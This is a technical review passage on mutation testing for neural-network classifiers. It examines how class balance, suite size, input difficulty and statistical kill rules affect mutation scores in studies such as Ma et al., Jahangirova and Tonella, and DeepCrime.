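Applying the suite recipes to such models would raise new problems. In the ten-digit classifier, only 15 of about 9,600 adjustable numbers are in the quantum circuit and the rest are in ordinary layers before and after it, so mutants that alter only gates would leave most of the classifier untouched. Accuracy also tends to drop sharply as classes are added. Park and colleagues cite an earlier 49-qubit classifier that reached 96 per cent on two digits but only 55 per cent on four. A tester who kept only correctly labelled images would discard almost half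 of the four-digit images, including most of the difficult ones, before building any suites.

Once trained, an ordinary neural network normally gives the same output every time it is given the same image. The repeated predictions in this experiment vary only because measurement is random, whereas Jahangirova and Tonella compared separately trained copies. If a tester applied Shao and colleagues' rule unchanged to one ordinary network and one mutant of it, neither accuracy would vary, so a single changed label would be enough to kill the mutant, as in single-input killing. The scores would then depend much more on the number of images in the suite.

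## Suites dominated by one class

The skewed suite dates from 2018, when Ma and colleagues used it to test their class-level mutation score. They needed pairs of suites in which one was clearly better, but no existing test set had a known quality. They therefore assumed that a suite covering all ten classes evenly is better than one of the same size drawn mostly from one class, and checked whether the even suite scored higher. Shao and colleagues made the same assumption with their ten-to-one suites.

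### Even and skewed suites in the first experiment

For each skewed suite, the researchers chose a class at random and drew about 80 per cent of the inputs from it and the rest from the other nine classes. A suite contained either 5,000 training images or 1,000 test images. They drew every pair of suites five times and averaged the results.

Two of the three classifiers were MNIST networks, a smaller one with 97.0 per cent test accuracy and a larger one with 98.7 per cent. The third was a CIFAR-10 network that reached 97.1 per cent on its training images but only 78.3 per cent on test images. Images that the original classifier mislabelled did not count, so a class-balanced CIFAR-10 suite of 1,000 test images shrank to about 780.

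Most of the pre-training mutants came from damaging 1 per cent of the training data, and most of the post-training mutants came from altering 1 per cent of the weights or neurons. The researchers discarded mutants with error rates above 20 per cent because they behaved too differently from the original. The table shows the percentage of a suite's inputs that a mutant mislabels, averaged over the mutants.

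| Classifier and suite | Pre-training mutants, even | Pre-training mutants, skewed | Post-training mutants, even | Post-training mutants, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller MNIST, 5,000 training images | 2.43 | 0.13 | 4.55 | 4.30 |
| Smaller MNIST, 1,000 test images | 0.23 | 0.17 | 4.38 | 4.06 |
| Larger MNIST, 5,000 training images | 0.49 | 0.28 | 1.67 | 1.56 |
| Larger MNIST, 1,000 test images | 0.66 | 0.21 | 1.55 | 1.47 |
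| CIFAR-10, 5,000 training images | 3.84 | 2.99 | 9.11 | 7.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 test images | 17.20 | 13.44 | 11.48 | 9.00 |

The even suite has the higher error rate in all twelve comparisons, though the gap ranges from a factor of nearly 19 (2.43 against 0.13) to almost nothing (1.55 against 1.47). The even suites also have higher mutation scores throughout, but the paper shows these scores only as bar charts.

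### What skew does to a class-level score

Suppose each input has a 0.01 chance of exposing a mutant, whatever its class. By the earlier formula, an even suite of 1,000 inputs, with 100 per class, has a 0.63 chance of killing the mutant for any given class. Its expected class-level score is therefore also 0.63.

A skewed suite has 800 inputs of one class and about 22 of each of the others. It is almost certain to kill the mutant for the dominant class, but has only a 0.20 chance of killing each of the other nine. Its expected score is (1.00 + 9 × 0.20) / 10, or 0.28, which an even suite could match with only about 330 inputs. The gap is smaller for larger suites. With 5,000 inputs, the expected score is 0.99 for an even suite and 0.71 for a skewed one.

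Each suite of 1,000 inputs contains ten exposing inputs on average, so either is almost certain to kill the mutant under the single-input rule. The class-level score falls because it counts each exposed class only once, so it would fall even if all classes were equally hard and equally damaged.

### Why the error rate fell as well

The lower error rates are harder to explain. Each class has a one in ten chance of dominating a skewed suite, so its expected share is 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 2.2, or 10 per cent, the same as in an even suite. Averaged over all choices of dominant class, skew should therefore not change the error rate.

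The small gaps between even and skewed test suites could be due to luck in the choice of dominant class. Ma and colleagues ran each class's test images separately against the post-training mutants, and error rates differed widely between classes. Mutants of the smaller MNIST network mislabelled 1.48 per cent of the 3s and 10.45 per cent of the 8s. On these figures, a skewed suite should have an error rate of about 2.1 per cent if 3s dominate and 9.0 per cent if 8s do. The average error rate over five random choices of dominant class has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, which is larger than the reported gap of 0.32. For the larger MNIST network, the standard deviation is about 0.27 and the gap is 0.08.

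The fact that all twelve results favour the even suite is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers used each pair of suites against both kinds of mutant, so the twelve comparisons rest on six groups of draws. If each group were equally likely to favour either suite, all six would favour the even one by chance one time in 64. For the smaller MNIST network, the even suite's chance is a little better than half, because five random choices miss the 8s 59 per cent of the time, and the skewed average then usually comes out low.

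Luck can't explain the largest gap, however. Every class keeps at least 2.2 per cent of a skewed suite, against 10 per cent of an even one, so skew alone cannot push the expected error rate below 22 per cent of the rate on an even suite. For the smaller MNIST network, the rate on even training suites was 2.43 per cent, which gives a minimum of 0.54 per cent, but the rate on skewed training suites was 0.13 per cent. The 2.43 per cent is itself odd, because pre-training mutants of the same network mislabelled only 0.23 per cent of the inputs in the even test suites, and there is no obvious reason for training images to expose ten times as many errors.

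The rule that removes badly damaged mutants may explain the gap between 2.43 and 0.13. The paper's description fits either a single check of the 20 per cent limit on the whole test set or a separate check for each suite. If the researchers checked each suite separately, the two suites in a pair could have faced different mutants. For example, a mutant that mislabels half the images of one class and nothing else has an error rate of 5 per cent on an even suite. On a skewed suite, its error rate is about 40 per cent if the damaged class dominates and 1.1 per cent if another class does. These rates average 5 per cent over all ten choices of dominant class, but the limit removes the mutant in the 40 per cent case, which leaves an average of 1.1 per cent. If a dozen mutants in a hundred fell just under the limit on the even suites and just over it on the skewed ones, they could produce a gap of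 about that size.

Ma and colleagues describe the class-by-class test as reusing the earlier mutants, but for CIFAR-10 they probably did not count exactly the same ones both times. The error rates of the ten classes average 8.99 per cent, so an even suite drawn from the same images should come out close to 9 per cent. The even suites came out at 11.48 per cent, while the skewed suites came out at 9.00.

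### Scores for single classes, and test images against training images

In the class-by-class test, the images of one class can score at most 10 of the 100 percentage points. For the smaller MNIST network, scores ranged from 6.25 for the 3s to 9.72 for the 8s. Scores for the larger network ranged much more widely, from 1.59 for the 0s to 8.41 for the 9s. The CIFAR-10 classes scored between 7.56 and 9.74.

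The researchers suggest that developers strengthen the test images of low-scoring classes. That is sensible if the images are too easy, but a class may also score low because mutations rarely affect how the model classifies it. The 0s may score 1.59 because few of the mutants misclassify any 0 at all, in which case collecting more 0s would achieve little.

A class can have a higher error rate than another but a lower score. On the smaller MNIST network, mutants mislabelled 3.50 per cent of the 1s and 1.81 per cent of the 2s, yet the 1s scored 8.75 and the 2s scored 9.03. The errors on the 1s were concentrated in fewer mutants.

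Ma and colleagues also point out that a larger suite can do worse than a smaller one. On CIFAR-10, the 1,000 test images had a higher error rate than the 5,000 training images in all four matched comparisons, with the widest gap at 17.20 against 3.84. Error rate is a proportion, so size alone does not raise it. But the smaller suites also had higher mutation scores, although size should help on that measure.

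The likely reason is that the network had already fitted the training images and labelled most of them with a wide margin. Ordinary variation between training runs probably also explains part of the 17.20 per cent.

### A later version with language models

In *MILE*, Wei, Zhang and Sun (2024) applied the same design to language models that learn a classification task from 20 worked examples in the prompt. Their mutants are altered prompts, for example with one wrong label or with the examples in a different order. Each skewed suite drew half its inputs from one class and the other half evenly from all classes. The researchers made each class dominant in turn and averaged the scores, so the result did not depend on which class they chose. Across three models and five tasks, the even suites killed 67.6 per cent of the mutants and the skewed suites killed 44.2 per cent.

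The class mix alone can't produce all of that gap. Each skewed suite contains an even suite half its size, and halving a random suite can at most halve its expected score, but one model's score on a film-review task fell from 54.2 to 20.4 per cent. Wei and colleagues also report a second score, averaged over inputs, which fell from 32.7 to 14.3 per cent, although it should barely change when each class dominates in turn. Chance differences between the inputs in each suite may explain part of the gap, since one ambiguous review could kill dozens of similar mutants at once.

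### When a skewed suite is the right one

These experiments treat an even mix of classes as the ideal, which suits a tester who wants to find faults in every class. To predict how often the classifier will fail in use, a tester instead needs the mix of classes it will receive there. Software engineers call the expected pattern of use the operational profile, and *DeepSample* (2024), a study of sampling methods for neural networks, describes a long tradition of drawing tests to match it. But an accurate classifier gets most of these inputs right, so testers spend much of their effort labelling inputs that reveal no faults.

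A test suite split evenly between classes can be badly misleading about performance in use. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that searches satellite radar images for a kind of ocean wave and passes its finds to experts. Its precision, the share of flagged images that show such a wave, was 0.794 on an even suite but 0.192 in operation.

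Most of the drop in precision comes from the change in class proportions. The classifier found 96 per cent of the waves, so a precision of 0.794 on a suite split evenly between images with and without waves means it flagged about 25 per cent of the empty images. In practice, only about one image in twenty shows a wave. At the same rates, the classifier would flag about 5 images with waves and 24 without in every hundred, for a precision of 0.17.

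The researchers then tested an improved classifier on a suite with the operational mix of one wave in twenty. Its precision was 0.996 on an evenly split suite, 0.927 on the matched suite and 0.794 in operation, so the matched suite gave a closer estimate that was still too high. The classifier was worse at separating waves from other patterns on the live images. The class mix can't explain the drop from the matched suite, because the images that experts checked had a higher share of waves, which should have raised precision. The operational figure also doesn't come from a random sample, because the experts tended to review images that the classifier scored highly.

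Reweighting can sometimes replace a matched suite. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) consider label shift, in which the class frequencies change but the mix of inputs within each class stays the same. A tester can then weight each result by its class's share in deployment divided by that class's share in the suite. If a classifier is right about 90 per cent of ill patients and 80 per cent of healthy ones, its accuracy is 85 per cent on an even suite and 80.5 per cent in a clinic where 5 per cent of patients are ill. Weights can also reflect how harmful each kind of error is, since missing an illness may be much worse than a false alarm. Reweighting classes cannot correct for harder inputs within a class, as with the live wave images.

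Very rare classes cause problems for both natural and even suites. In *PhreshPhish*, Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) built test sets for detecting fraudulent websites in which 0.05 to 5 per cent of the pages are fraudulent. At 0.05 per cent, a suite of 10,000 pages contains only five fraudulent ones, too few to measure how many the classifier misses. An even suite of 2,000 pages has enough fraudulent pages, but its 1,000 legitimate pages are too few to measure the false-alarm rate accurately. When 0.05 per cent of pages are fraudulent, a classifier that catches 90 per cent of them has a precision of 0.31 if it wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of legitimate pages, and 0.18 if it wrongly flags 0.2 per cent. On the even suite, these rates would produce an average of one and two false alarms respectively, a difference too small to detect reliably.

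Some researchers now report results on both the natural mix of classes and an even one. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of network intrusion detection, uses a natural test set of about 3.1 million records, 95 per cent of them attacks, and a balanced set containing all 163,513 harmless records and an equal number of attacks. A classifier that labelled every record an attack would be 95 per cent accurate on the first set and 50 per cent accurate on the second.

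A classifier can score lower on a sample with equal numbers from each class than on one with natural class proportions. In *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model*, Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal (2026) had a model label tissue images in nine classes. They averaged its accuracy as they included more of its answers, from most to least confident. With one way of asking for the answer, the result was 0.18 on an even sample and 0.32 on images in their natural proportions, because the even sample contained more images from the classes on which the model failed. They decided not to treat any figure from an even sample as a property of the model until they had checked it at natural frequencies.

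### Reporting each class separately

Results for each class let readers work out the accuracy for any mix of classes they expect. *SyntaxBench* (2026) describes a small language model that had to recognise palindromes. It classified 43 per cent of the palindromes and 96.5 per cent of the other words correctly, for an overall accuracy of about 70 per cent. The same model would score 54 per cent on a suite with 80 per cent palindromes, and 86 per cent on one with 20 per cent palindromes.

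*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends averaging the classes' accuracies with equal weight, so that the result doesn't depend on how common each class is in the suite. A skewed suite still makes that average less reliable, because it has few images of the rare classes. If the true accuracy on a class is 90 per cent, the standard error of the estimate is 3 points with 100 images and more than 6 points with 22.

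Balanced accuracy weights every class equally, which is also a choice about which errors matter. In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), adapting a classifier to heavily skewed class frequencies raised its accuracy but lowered its balanced accuracy, because it missed more inputs from the rare classes than before.

A single average can hide a weak class, even when the training data are balanced. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, report an ImageNet classifier with 100 per cent accuracy on its best class and 16 per cent on its worst. Pukowski and Osmani (2025), in *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling*, trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs divided equally among 100 classes, and found accuracies of 95 per cent for motorcycles and 51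 per cent for boys. They recommend publishing the gap between easy and hard classes, which averaged 16.5 percentage points on CIFAR-100, alongside the overall figure.

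## Small suites, and easy against difficult suites of equal size

Jahangirova and Tonella varied the size of a test suite and the difficulty of its inputs separately. They compared random samples of two sizes, and then an easy suite with a difficult suite of the same size.

### Five systems and 23,760 mutants

The experiment covers four image classifiers and a program that steers a car. Two of the classifiers classify MNIST digits. The plain MNIST network slides small filters across the image to pick out features such as edges, and reached 99.0 per cent accuracy. The transfer network first learns the digits 0 to 4, then keeps its filters and retrains only its last layers on the digits 5 to 9, where it also reached 99.0 per cent.

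The other two classifiers label CIFAR-10 photographs. A plain network reached 76.0 per cent, and a residual network, which has shortcuts that carry signals past some of its layers, reached 74.3 per cent. The steering program predicts the angle of the wheel from a camera image.

The researchers took 20 kinds of alteration from earlier tools and applied most of them at several strengths. For example, they deleted between 5 and 100 per cent of the training images of one digit. They made a batch of 20 or 25 mutants at each setting, 23,760 in total, and 16,300 of these required a full training run. The statistical test gives one verdict per batch, so the mutants yielded only about 1,000 verdicts.

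Statistical killing needs these batches of copies because retraining alone changes a network's accuracy. Jahangirova and Tonella also gave the copies different random splits of the images, 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for testing.

### Where a fixed accuracy drop fails

A simpler rule would count a mutant as killed whenever its accuracy falls by more than a fixed amount. The researchers tried limits of 1, 5 and 10 per cent and compared the results with those from their statistical method.

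On the plain MNIST network, the statistical test detected the removal of training images of the digit 0 once at least 75 per cent of them were gone. The 1 per cent limit registered no kill until 99 per cent were gone, and then in only 21 of 25 runs. Even with every 0 removed, the 10 per cent limit did not register a kill in every run. A network trained without 0s misclassifies nearly all of them, but they make up only about a tenth of the test images, so overall accuracy can fall by only about 10 points.

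The same 1 per cent limit could also be too loose. When the researchers mislabelled 5 or 10 per cent of one class's training images, some runs of the plain CIFAR-10 network exceeded the limit even though the statistical test showed no effect. With 25 per cent mislabelled, the test registered a kill, but only 6 of 25 runs exceeded the limit.

### How they varied size and difficulty

The full test suites had 14,000 images for the plain MNIST network, 6,805 for the transfer network, 12,000 for each CIFAR-10 network and 1,103 for the steering program. The researchers drew random samples of 50 and 5 per cent from each. They list 1,990 images for the transfer network's 5 per cent suite, but 5 per cent of 6,805 is about 340, so the figure may be a misprint.

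For the classifiers, an image is difficult if the original network labelled it wrongly, or correctly but with confidence below a cut-off. The rest are easy. The researchers set the cut-off at 0.7 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0, the maximum, for MNIST, so that the two groups would be similar in size. They then removed images at random until the easy and difficult suites were equal, with 3,644 images each for the plain MNIST network, 1,672 for the transfer network and 4,922 for the CIFAR-10 networks.

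### The scores

The table shows the results for the four classifiers but not for the steering program, because the surprise tool works only for classifiers. Mutation scores and neuron coverage are percentages, but the paper gives no unit for the surprise figures.

| Measure | Classifier | Random 5% | Random 50% | Easy | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation score | MNIST, plain | 54 | 76 | 33 | 70 |
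| Mutation score | MNIST, transfer | 60 | 80 | 50 | 60 |
| Mutation score | CIFAR-10, plain | 33 | 50 | 40 | 45 |
| Mutation score | CIFAR-10, residual | 65 | 57 | 25 | 48 |
| Neuron coverage | MNIST, plain | 51 | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| Neuron coverage | MNIST, transfer | 42 | 46 | 47 | 42 |
| Neuron coverage | CIFAR-10, plain | 35 | 35 | 35 | 34 |
| Neuron coverage | CIFAR-10, residual | 41 | 42 | 43 | 43 |
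| Likelihood surprise | MNIST, plain | 27.10 | 11.95 | 8.36 | 24.85 |
| Likelihood surprise | MNIST, transfer | 0.665 | 1.09 | 0.60 | 1.04 |
| Likelihood surprise | CIFAR-10, plain | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Likelihood surprise | CIFAR-10, residual | 3.75 | 5.19 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Distance surprise | MNIST, plain | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Distance surprise | MNIST, transfer | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
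| Distance surprise | CIFAR-10, plain | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Distance surprise | CIFAR-10, residual | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The difficult suite has a higher mutation score than the easy one on all four classifiers, by between 5 points (the plain CIFAR-10 network) and 37 points (the plain MNIST network). The way the researchers sorted the images probably gave the easy suite an advantage. If they used the same copies of the original classifier to sort the images and to run the test, as the description suggests, then the original is always right on the easy images and a mutant can only do worse on them, while a mutant can only do better on the images the original got wrong.

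The experiment does not show that difficult images do better than a random sample. The random 50 per cent suite outscored the difficult suite on every classifier, but it had about twice as many images on MNIST, though only 1.2 times as many on CIFAR-10. A random suite of the same size as the difficult one would have tested this directly, but the experiment did not include one.

Jahangirova and Tonella write that the 50 per cent suite scored higher than the 5 per cent suite on every system, but their table gives the 50 per cent suite 57 and the 5 per cent suite 65 on the residual network. The two numbers may have been swapped by mistake, though a real reversal is also possible under statistical killing.

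Neuron coverage differs little between easy and difficult suites. The largest difference is 5 points, on the transfer network, where the easy suite has the higher coverage. A few hundred ordinary images probably activate most of the neurons that the whole collection would. Distance surprise is identical for easy and difficult suites in every comparison.

Likelihood surprise does better, separating easy suites from difficult ones on both MNIST networks, but barely on the residual network and not at all on the plain CIFAR-10 network. However, on the plain MNIST network it falls from 27.10 to 11.95 when the random sample grows tenfold. The researchers suspect that their density estimates were poor with so few images. Another possible cause is the range of surprise values that the tool divides into intervals. If each suite's own highest value sets the upper limit, one extreme image in a large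 suite can stretch the range and leave most intervals empty.

### Sampling error

Accuracy measured on one random suite will differ a little from accuracy on another. If the true accuracy is a and the suite has n independent inputs, the standard error is

√(a(1 − a) / n).

For the plain CIFAR-10 network, which has an accuracy of 76 per cent, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 0.39 percentage points on the full 12,000 images, 0.55 on 6,000 and 1.74 on 600. For the plain MNIST network it is 0.08 points on 14,000 images, 0.12 on 7,000 and 0.37 on 700. Halving a suite multiplies the standard error by the square root of 2, or about 1.41, and cutting the suite to a twentieth multiplies it by about 4.5.

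This sampling error affects which mutants die. The copies had different test images, so it added to the spread between their accuracies. With twenty copies on each side, a kill requires a drop of roughly 0.64 times that spread. If sampling error were the only source of spread, the drop would have to be about 1.1 points with 600 CIFAR-10 images and 0.35 points with 6,000. A mutant that lowers accuracy by half a point would usually survive the small suite and die on the large one. Random variation in training adds to the spread on both suites, so their size matters less. If all copies shared one set of test images, most of the sampling error would cancel out.

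### More inputs, fewer kills

A mutant killed by a single image stays killed when the suite grows. If the kill instead depends on a statistical difference between average accuracies, extra inputs can undo it by making that difference harder to detect.

Suppose twenty copies of the original network average 97 correct answers out of 100 and twenty copies of the mutant average 95, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group. Cohen's d is 1, and the mutant is killed. Now add 100 images so ambiguous that every copy of either network has an independent 50 per cent chance of classifying each one correctly. The averages become 73.5 and 72.5 per cent, and the standard deviation rises to about 2.7 percentage points. Cohen's d falls to 0.37, the p-value rises to about 0.25, and the mutant survives.

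The per-input test of Kim and colleagues avoids this problem. They also suggest counting how many inputs kill each mutant, which could distinguish two suites that kill the same mutants, but they had not yet tested how well this works.

A statistical verdict also depends on which copies the tester trained. In *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2022) trained 200 copies of an MNIST classifier and 200 copies of each of five mutants, which were trained with part of the data removed. They repeatedly drew 20 copies of the original and 20 of a mutant and ran the statistical test, always on the same test suite. The test killed the mutant that had lost 31 per cent of its data in every draw, but killed the one that had lost 12 per cent in only 47 per cent of draws. Two testers who each trained their own copies would therefore disagree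 on the 12 per cent mutant about half the time.

When the test compared unaltered models with each other, it still reported a mutant in 6 per cent of draws, close to the 5 per cent expected from its p-value threshold. Tambon and colleagues recommend estimating the probability of a kill instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. A few borderline verdicts could explain the reversal on the residual network if its scores are based on only a few dozen mutations, but Jahangirova and Tonella do not report the number of mutations.

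### The dispute over suite size in ordinary software

Researchers who study ordinary software disagree about whether a high adequacy score shows that a suite is good or merely that it is large. A larger suite usually runs more code, kills more mutants and finds more faults, so these numbers rise together even if none of them is a good measure of how well the tests were chosen.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, drew 31,000 random suites from the tests of five large Java programs, with 1,000 suites at each size from 3 to 3,000 tests. They used a rank correlation to compare each suite's code coverage (the share of the program it runs) with the share of mutants it kills. The correlation is 1 if both measures put the suites in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

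Across suites of all sizes, the correlation for the simplest kind of coverage was between 0.81 and 0.95. Among suites of equal size, it was always lower. It fell to almost zero for Joda Time, a library for dates and times, but stayed between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents. Inozemtseva and Holmes advised against using coverage as a target and thought mutation score might be a good substitute.

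Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) found support for mutation score in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*. Using 357 real faults in five Java programs, they found that suites that kill more mutants also tend to detect more real faults, independently of code coverage. But they did not hold suite size fixed.

In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) measured how mutation scores correlated with the detection of 231 real faults in Java programs and 68 in C programs. Most correlations were between 0.35 and 0.75 when suite size varied, and between about 0.05 and 0.20 when it was held fixed. They concluded that much of the apparent link was an effect of size.

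They also found evidence in favour of mutation score. They compared the 10 per cent of suites with the highest mutation scores against all suites of the same size. The top suites were significantly more likely to detect 138 of the 231 Java faults and 59 of the 68 C faults. For those faults, the average improvement was 11 per cent in Java and 46 per cent in C.

Gopinath, Holmes and Just, who had published conflicting results in 2014, then joined five other researchers in a reply. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) argue that fixing the size can make a good measure look useless. A suite either detects a particular fault or does not, and a yes-or-no outcome can't correlate perfectly with a continuous score. If the scores follow a normal distribution and a share p of the suites detect the fault,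 the highest possible correlation is

φ(z) / √(p(1 − p)),

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve there. The maximum is 0.80 when half the suites detect the fault and 0.58 when 10 or 90 per cent do.

One example is a fault in the Closure compiler that 23 of 6,068 tests detect. A random tenth of the tests includes at least one of the 23 with probability 0.91, so the correlation cannot exceed 0.56. In larger suites detection is almost certain, and the correlation drops towards zero however good the score is. For another fault, which only one test detects, the correlation was higher at fixed sizes (between 0.57 and 0.70) than when sizes varied (0.39). If size were inflating the correlations, fixing it should have lowered this one too.

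Chen, Gopinath and colleagues also object that developers do not write tests by drawing a set number at random. In their experiment, they built suites by adding only tests that raised the score, and compared each with a random suite of the same size. Choosing tests by coverage or by mutants beat random choice, and using coverage until it was complete and then mutants worked best.

The two sides agree more than their papers' conclusions suggest. In both experiments, suites with higher mutation scores detected faults better, on average, than other suites of the same size. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a correlation coefficient is a suitable way to measure this relationship. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (Leith, 2026), which compares tests written by AI and by people, still relies on Papadakis and colleagues. Leith advises using mutation scores to rank suites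 of similar size, because nobody has established what a given score means for real faults. Even a ranking needs enough mutants. With 273 mutants, Leith's 95 per cent interval for a score of 48 per cent runs from 42 to 54.

### Comparing classifier suites of unequal size

Some objections to fixing suite size are weaker for classifiers. A software test may check one function or an entire program, while each input in an image suite is one labelled picture. People also build most image suites by random sampling. The limit on correlations still applies whenever the outcome is whether a suite detects one particular fault.

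Suite size has also misled researchers. In some early studies of neural-network coverage, they added adversarial images to a test suite, saw coverage rise, and took this as evidence that coverage responds to adversarial images. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, added ordinary images for comparison. They used a finer version of neuron coverage, which divides each neuron's range of outputs into 1,000 sections and counts how many the suite reaches. Coverage was 58.53 per cent with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and rose to 63.83 per cent when they added 5,000 adversarial images and to 64.50 per cent when they added 5,000 more ordinary images instead.

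Comparisons of equal-sized classifier suites have given little evidence that neuron coverage predicts how many faults a suite finds. For a small MNIST network, *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* reports correlations between neuron coverage and the number of faults found at five suite sizes from 100 to 1,000. They range from −0.06 to 0.24, and none is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. A measure of how varied the images are had higher correlations with the number of faults, from 0.28 to 0.39, all of them significant.

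A tester also needs an equal-sized comparison to judge a method that adds inputs. Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues (2021) report that *DeepMetis*, which generates inputs aimed at mutants a suite has missed, raises the suite's ability to detect mutants by 63 per cent on average. The enlarged suites also exposed mutants that had not been used to generate the inputs. To find out how much of such a gain comes from the choice of inputs, a tester can add the same number of random inputs to a second copy of the suite and compare the two.

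Separating the effect of size from that of difficulty matters when judging how someone chose the inputs. Someone who only has to choose between two finished suites can ignore the distinction, since a larger suite may be better because it is larger. Shao and colleagues' half-size suites are informative about size, and Jahangirova and Tonella's easy and difficult suites about difficulty, because each comparison deliberately varies only one factor. On the plain MNIST network, the difficult suite also beat the random 5 per cent suite, by 70 to 54, but it had five times as many images, so the result does not show how much of the lead came from difficulty.

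## Suites limited to high-confidence inputs

Jahangirova and Tonella classed an MNIST digit as easy if the network labelled it correctly with a confidence of 1. In *DeepCrime*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) used the same cut-off to create weak test suites. They used the ordinary suite as the strong one and removed every input with a confidence below 1 to make the weak one. This left 4,813 of 10,000 images for an MNIST classifier and 686 of 1,350 recordings for a classifier that recognises five speakers by voice.

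In theory, softmax never gives exactly 1, because every class gets some share of the probability. But in the 32-bit arithmetic that most neural networks use, the result rounds to 1 once the other classes together get less than about a ten-millionth of the probability. Roughly half of the inputs met this condition for both classifiers, so the cut-off is less strict than it sounds.

### The opposite rule for regression

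Two other systems in the experiment perform regression, meaning they predict numbers instead of classes, so they have no confidence score. One steers a simulated car from camera images, and the other estimates gaze direction from a picture of an eye. Humbatova and colleagues trained 20 copies of each system and kept the inputs on which the copies' errors varied most. This cut the steering suite from 2,432 inputs to 1,000 and the gaze suite from 25,857 to 4,000. They reasoned that damage shows up first on inputs that the original system predicts accurately and consistently, and that large, erratic errors would hide it.

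This gives "weak" nearly opposite meanings in the same experiment. The weak classifier suites contain the inputs on which the network is most confident, while the weak regression suites contain the inputs on which copies of the network are least consistent.

The regression rule also partly determines the result in advance. Inputs chosen for a wide spread between copies tend to produce a small Cohen's d, which makes a statistical kill less likely. If a mutant raises the average error by 0.01 and the spread between copies is also 0.01, d is 1. If the spread is 0.04, d is 0.25, and the mutant survives because DeepCrime requires a d of at least 0.5 for a kill.

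### Mutants based on reported faults

Humbatova and colleagues based their mutants on three collections of faults that developers had described in interviews or reported on GitHub and Stack Overflow. They left out faults that crash the program, since any test would expose those, and turned the rest into 35 kinds of alteration. The DeepCrime tool implements 24 of them. It can, for example, mislabel training images, delete some of the training data, stop training too early or change a layer's activation function.

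Many alterations have an adjustable strength, and the tool searches for the mildest version a suite can detect. For deleted training data, it starts by deleting 99 per cent. If the suite detects that, the tool tries about 50 per cent, then about 25 per cent if the suite detects that too, or 74 per cent if it doesn't. The tool keeps halving the range until it is at most 5 percentage points wide. When the options have no natural order, the tool tries them all. Each version needs 20 trained copies, so the experiment took 13,400 training runs.

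A limit found this way is only approximate. When Tambon and colleagues repeated DeepCrime's test on MNIST with different sets of 20 copies, a mutant missing 3 per cent of its training data was killed in 13 per cent of draws, and one missing 19 per cent was killed in 85 per cent. One tester might therefore put the limit at 3 per cent and another at 19 per cent. If the training data detect any deletion of 3 per cent or more, DeepCrime's formula would give the same suite a score of 1.00 with the first limit and 0.84 with the second.

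### How far the scores fell

Humbatova and colleagues define sensitivity as the fall in mutation score from the strong suite to the weak one, divided by the strong suite's score. A fall from 0.80 to 0.60 gives a sensitivity of 25 per cent. They compared DeepCrime with DeepMutation++, a successor to DeepMutation that alters trained networks.

| System | DeepCrime, strong | DeepCrime, weak | Sensitivity | DeepMutation++, strong | DeepMutation++, weak | Sensitivity |
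|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 1.000 | 0.119 | 88% | 0.059 | 0.051 | 14% |
| Speakers | 0.850 | 0.468 | 45% | 0.085 | 0.062 | 27% |
| Steering | 0.770 | 0.000 | 100% | 0.198 | 0.191 | 3% |
| Gaze | 0.925 | 0.622 | 33% | 0.334 | 0.277 | 17% |

Riccio and colleagues reused the weak MNIST suite and report that it failed to detect two serious faults, one in a network trained on only a tenth of the data and the other in a network trained for one pass through the data instead of twelve. Such networks presumably still classify the clearest digits correctly.

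The comparison between the tools is less convincing because their scores use different formulas. For DeepMutation++, the researchers took the share of mutants that each input exposes and averaged it over the suite. Deleting inputs at random would leave that average about the same, and deleting the most useful inputs lowers it only gradually. The MNIST scores imply that the deleted, uncertain images exposed 6.7 per cent of the mutants on average and the remaining ones 5.1 per cent. The deleted images were about a third more effective, yet the sensitivity is only 14 per cent. DeepCrime's score can fall much more sharply because it depends on whether a whole suite passes a statistical threshold.

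Humbatova and colleagues also excluded alterations for which 20 copies gave too little statistical power for a reliable verdict. This removed eight of the 18 kinds they could apply to the MNIST network, so the perfect score on the strong suite is based on at most ten kinds.

### Weakening weights instead of reversing them

Kim and colleagues made a fairer comparison when they introduced MuFF, a tool that avoids retraining by altering trained networks. They scored all three tools with DeepCrime's formula and gave DeepMutation++ the same kind of search for barely detectable settings. They also required each batch of mutants to have a stable average accuracy, much as Shao and colleagues later did for quantum classifiers.

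The researchers suspected that DeepMutation++ had scored poorly because its changes to the network were too abrupt. Several of these changes switch neurons off or reverse the sign of their output, and any suite can detect a network damaged that badly. When the researchers made 20 mutants of one MNIST network by reversing the sign of neurons' output, the mutants disagreed about 99.97 per cent of the training images.

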